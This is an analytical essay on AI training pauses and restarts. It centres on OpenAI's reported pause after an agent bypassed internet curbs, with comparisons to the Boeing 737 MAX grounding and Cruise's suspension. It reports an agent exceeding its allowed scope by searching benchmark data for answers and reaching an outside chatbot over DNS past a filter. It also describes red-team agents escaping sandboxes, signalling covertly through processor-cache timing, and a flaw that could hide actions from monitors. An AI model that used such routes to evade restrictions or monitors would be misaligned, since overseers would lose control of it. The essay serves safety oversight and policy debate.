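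The next incident came 23 days later. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes a training task in which an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's data in the stored copy and looked for the answer there.

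That didn't work either, so the agent tried to contact a public chatbot. A filter blocked the direct request, but the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses, could still reach the outside. The agent found a public service that would pass questions to a chatbot over DNS. After a test question about the capital of France, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to reach the web.

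The monitors flagged the run quickly, but it did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff were unsure whether it ought to have stopped, and ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had introduced its 30-minute rule a month earlier and meant it to prevent such delays.

OpenAI's safety case, its argument and evidence that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. That assumption was now false, and other runs may have depended on it too. OpenAI paused those runs until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses.

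KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to September 2, but OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says September 20. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, but it counts from September 20, when it stopped only the affected run. Its September report says it "subsequently" decided to pause the others, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places that decision hours after a separate disclosure on Friday, September 25. Most of the work therefore stopped for about six days.

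### What counts as passing

OpenAI's condition about closing the gap was good because engineers can repeat the agent's trick and see whether it still works. The condition about red-teaming was weaker because it didn't specify what the testing had to show, so OpenAI could have met it whatever the testers found.

OpenAI had teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest cyber skills, try to break out of the research environments. In the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with one another across barriers. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes one method, in which agents altered data in a processor's cache and timed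 how long it took to load.

OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and concluded that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This standard is much weaker than finding no route at all, but it may still be reasonable, since monitors can catch an agent that takes a difficult or conspicuous route. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had published it with its September conditions, before anyone knew the results.

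A company in this position also needs to estimate how many flaws its testers missed. One method, borrowed from counting wild animals, is to have two teams search independently and see how far their findings overlap. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10:

- If eight flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 different flaws, so about one remains.
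- If only three are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 3 = 40. The teams have found 19, so about 21 remain.

The company might restart in the first case and should keep looking in the second. The method assumes that the teams search in different ways and that every flaw is about equally easy to find. Teams of agents that run on the same model will probably notice the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the estimate too low. At least one team should use a different model or be made up of people.

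### What the pauses changed

The August pause left OpenAI with better monitoring, and the quick alert in September is some evidence that the monitoring worked. Containment improved less than the company had hoped. OpenAI said in August that it had designed its network controls so that one compromised service could not by itself give a model internet access, but in September a model got access through a single gap in the DNS filtering.

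After that incident, OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the agent's access, and limited DNS queries to an approved list. It also reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming and made the results part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. Most of these changes address the question the September pause was about.

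Other companies also benefited. The agents discovered that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but released a new version only after OpenAI told them it was one.

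If OpenAI had looked for these flaws without pausing, a model in training might have found one before the testers did, just as the September agent found the DNS gap first.

The ban on live internet access is a smaller change than some headlines suggest, because the September agent was already supposed to use a stored copy of the web. OpenAI has now strengthened that separation and made it general policy for frontier training. Engadget notes that the ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI has not said what those safeguards would be. The lack of an end date does little harm here, because OpenAI says that training and most evaluations don't need the live web. However, staff or customers may be the first to use a model trained this way on the live web, so they will need to monitor that stage closely.

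### What outsiders could check

OpenAI restarted training on October 1 but did not announce the restart publicly until October 23. The reason for the pause was also easy to misread, because Condon's report connects it with agents that had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, while OpenAI's own report gives the DNS incident as the cause.

Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's internal system in 2026, and their findings are a reason for caution about the company's own tests. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This is more serious than an ordinary bug because OpenAI's restart relied partly on monitors to catch any agent that escaped. OpenAI told the reviewers it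 had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly confirmed that the patches worked, though nothing suggests that they failed, and the review was not a condition of restarting. Under the company's 2025 framework, a group of its own leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop work that it can't sufficiently safeguard, but its executives decide when safeguards are insufficient and when they have become sufficient.

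Outsiders can review confidential evidence without publishing it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that it had left out no confidential information important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers couldn't see all the evidence, but they could tell from this statement whether the missing parts would have changed the result.

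Such a review can be cooperative. A reviewer at Redwood Research who examined a developer's safety analysis argued that outsiders need to hold companies accountable for having enough evidence for their claims about risk, but mostly agreed with the analysis. For a restart, the developer could give reviewers its list of flaws and repairs and let them retry the old attacks. Even two days of this before October 1 would have settled more questions than a long public statement afterwards.

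### The return of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators took much longer to allow a restart and left less of the process to the manufacturer. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight software acting on a faulty reading from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane for 20 months, until November 18, 2020.

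The FAA published its proposed conditions for returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service in August 2020 and invited comments before finalizing them. Boeing had to reroute some wiring and change the flight-control software so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Airlines had to retrain their pilots, test the sensors on each stored aircraft and fly it once without passengers. The FAA had previously let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, but for the return it approved each newly built MAX itself.

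Regulators in Canada, Brazil and the European Union ran their own reviews. Canada and the EU added a procedure that let pilots silence a false stall warning of the kind that had distracted the crews in the crashes. China's regulator cleared the aircraft in December 2021, subject to modifications, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023. Going through several reviews took Boeing longer, but the later regulators asked for measures that the FAA had not required.

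OpenAI's pause could reasonably be much shorter than the grounding of Boeing's planes. The September agent is not known to have hurt anyone, and engineers can retest a network filter in minutes, while airlines had to train thousands of pilots. It is more troubling that no outsider had the power to delay OpenAI's restart. Boeing also wanted its planes back in service sooner, but in December 2019 the FAA's head told the company that its schedule was unrealistic, and Boeing had to wait.

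Even a careful review before a system returns to service covers only the problems regulators asked about. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it, a fault unrelated to the flight software. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and let them return about three weeks later, each after passing an inspection. It also stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production until the company improved quality control at the factory, where the mistake had been made. That limit stayed in place after the grounding ended.

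### Cruise: a suspension that became permanent

In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide.

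Cruise fixed the software fault quickly, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a similar crash. But the suspension had no set length, and regulators also had to decide whether they could trust the company. Its chief executive resigned, and a year later Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. It put some cars back on the road in 2024 with people at the wheel. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, and Cruise never resumed carrying passengers without a driver.

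That may have been a good outcome, because a company that misleads its regulator about an injury has a weak claim to put driverless cars on public roads. But nobody decided that Cruise should never return. If California had decided that, it could have revoked the permits and given its reasons, and the company could have appealed. Instead, the suspension continued until Cruise's owner lost interest, and no one established whether the repaired cars were safe enough.

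Separate conditions for the software and for Cruise's honesty might have led to a clearer end. Engineers could have tested the new software in weeks. An outside monitor with access to Cruise's crash records could have checked the company's honesty for six months, after which the state would have had to restore or revoke the permits. General Motors might still have given up, but it would have known what Cruise had to show and when the state would decide.

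### When people notice only the cost

A pause can also end too soon, because the people who order it see the disruption it causes but rarely see the harm it prevents. Suppose a fault has a 5 percent chance of causing a break-in next month, and the break-in would be bad enough to justify a month's pause. In 19 cases out of 20, no break-in would have happened even without the pause. Staff who say after a well-judged pause that they could have kept working will usually be right, and they may resist the next one.

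The costs of responding to an attack are easy to count, but there is no similar figure for an intrusion that didn't take place. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements.

The best substitute is a record of what people learned during the pause. Testers can list the escape routes they found and closed, and note whether a model in training could have used each one, so that managers can weigh these findings against the lost weeks. OpenAI told Condon's news agency that it expects to pause again, so it has good reason to keep such records. The person who approves the restart should also be someone whose project isn't waiting on it.

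No public evidence shows that cost decided the date of either restart. But OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards. That test would be hard for an outsider to use, because confidence can rise when people are tired of waiting as well as when engineers have fixed something.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: between a pause and abandonment

OpenAI accepted a commercial cost with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said in September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI described it as held back. The company had reportedly kept the base model for further training. (A base model is what a developer has after the first and usually most expensive stage of training, before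 later stages shape how the model follows instructions and uses tools.)

Keeping the base makes sense if the fault came from the later stages, because OpenAI can repeat those with different rewards without repeating the first. It was stricter with the model from the September 20 incident, which it decided not to train any further even though the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. Giving up one run is a modest sacrifice for not having to wonder what else that model learned, but discarding a base on which OpenAI planned to build several products would be a much larger one.

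The weakness of this middle course is that a stop on one named release doesn't automatically apply to the next. If OpenAI trains the same base again and calls the result GPT-6.2, staff could treat it as a new product with no history of failures. GPT-6.2 should have to pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, along with new ones, because the further training may have taught it to pass the old tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI could publish the two sets of results side by side so that customers could see whether the model had been repaired or only renamed.
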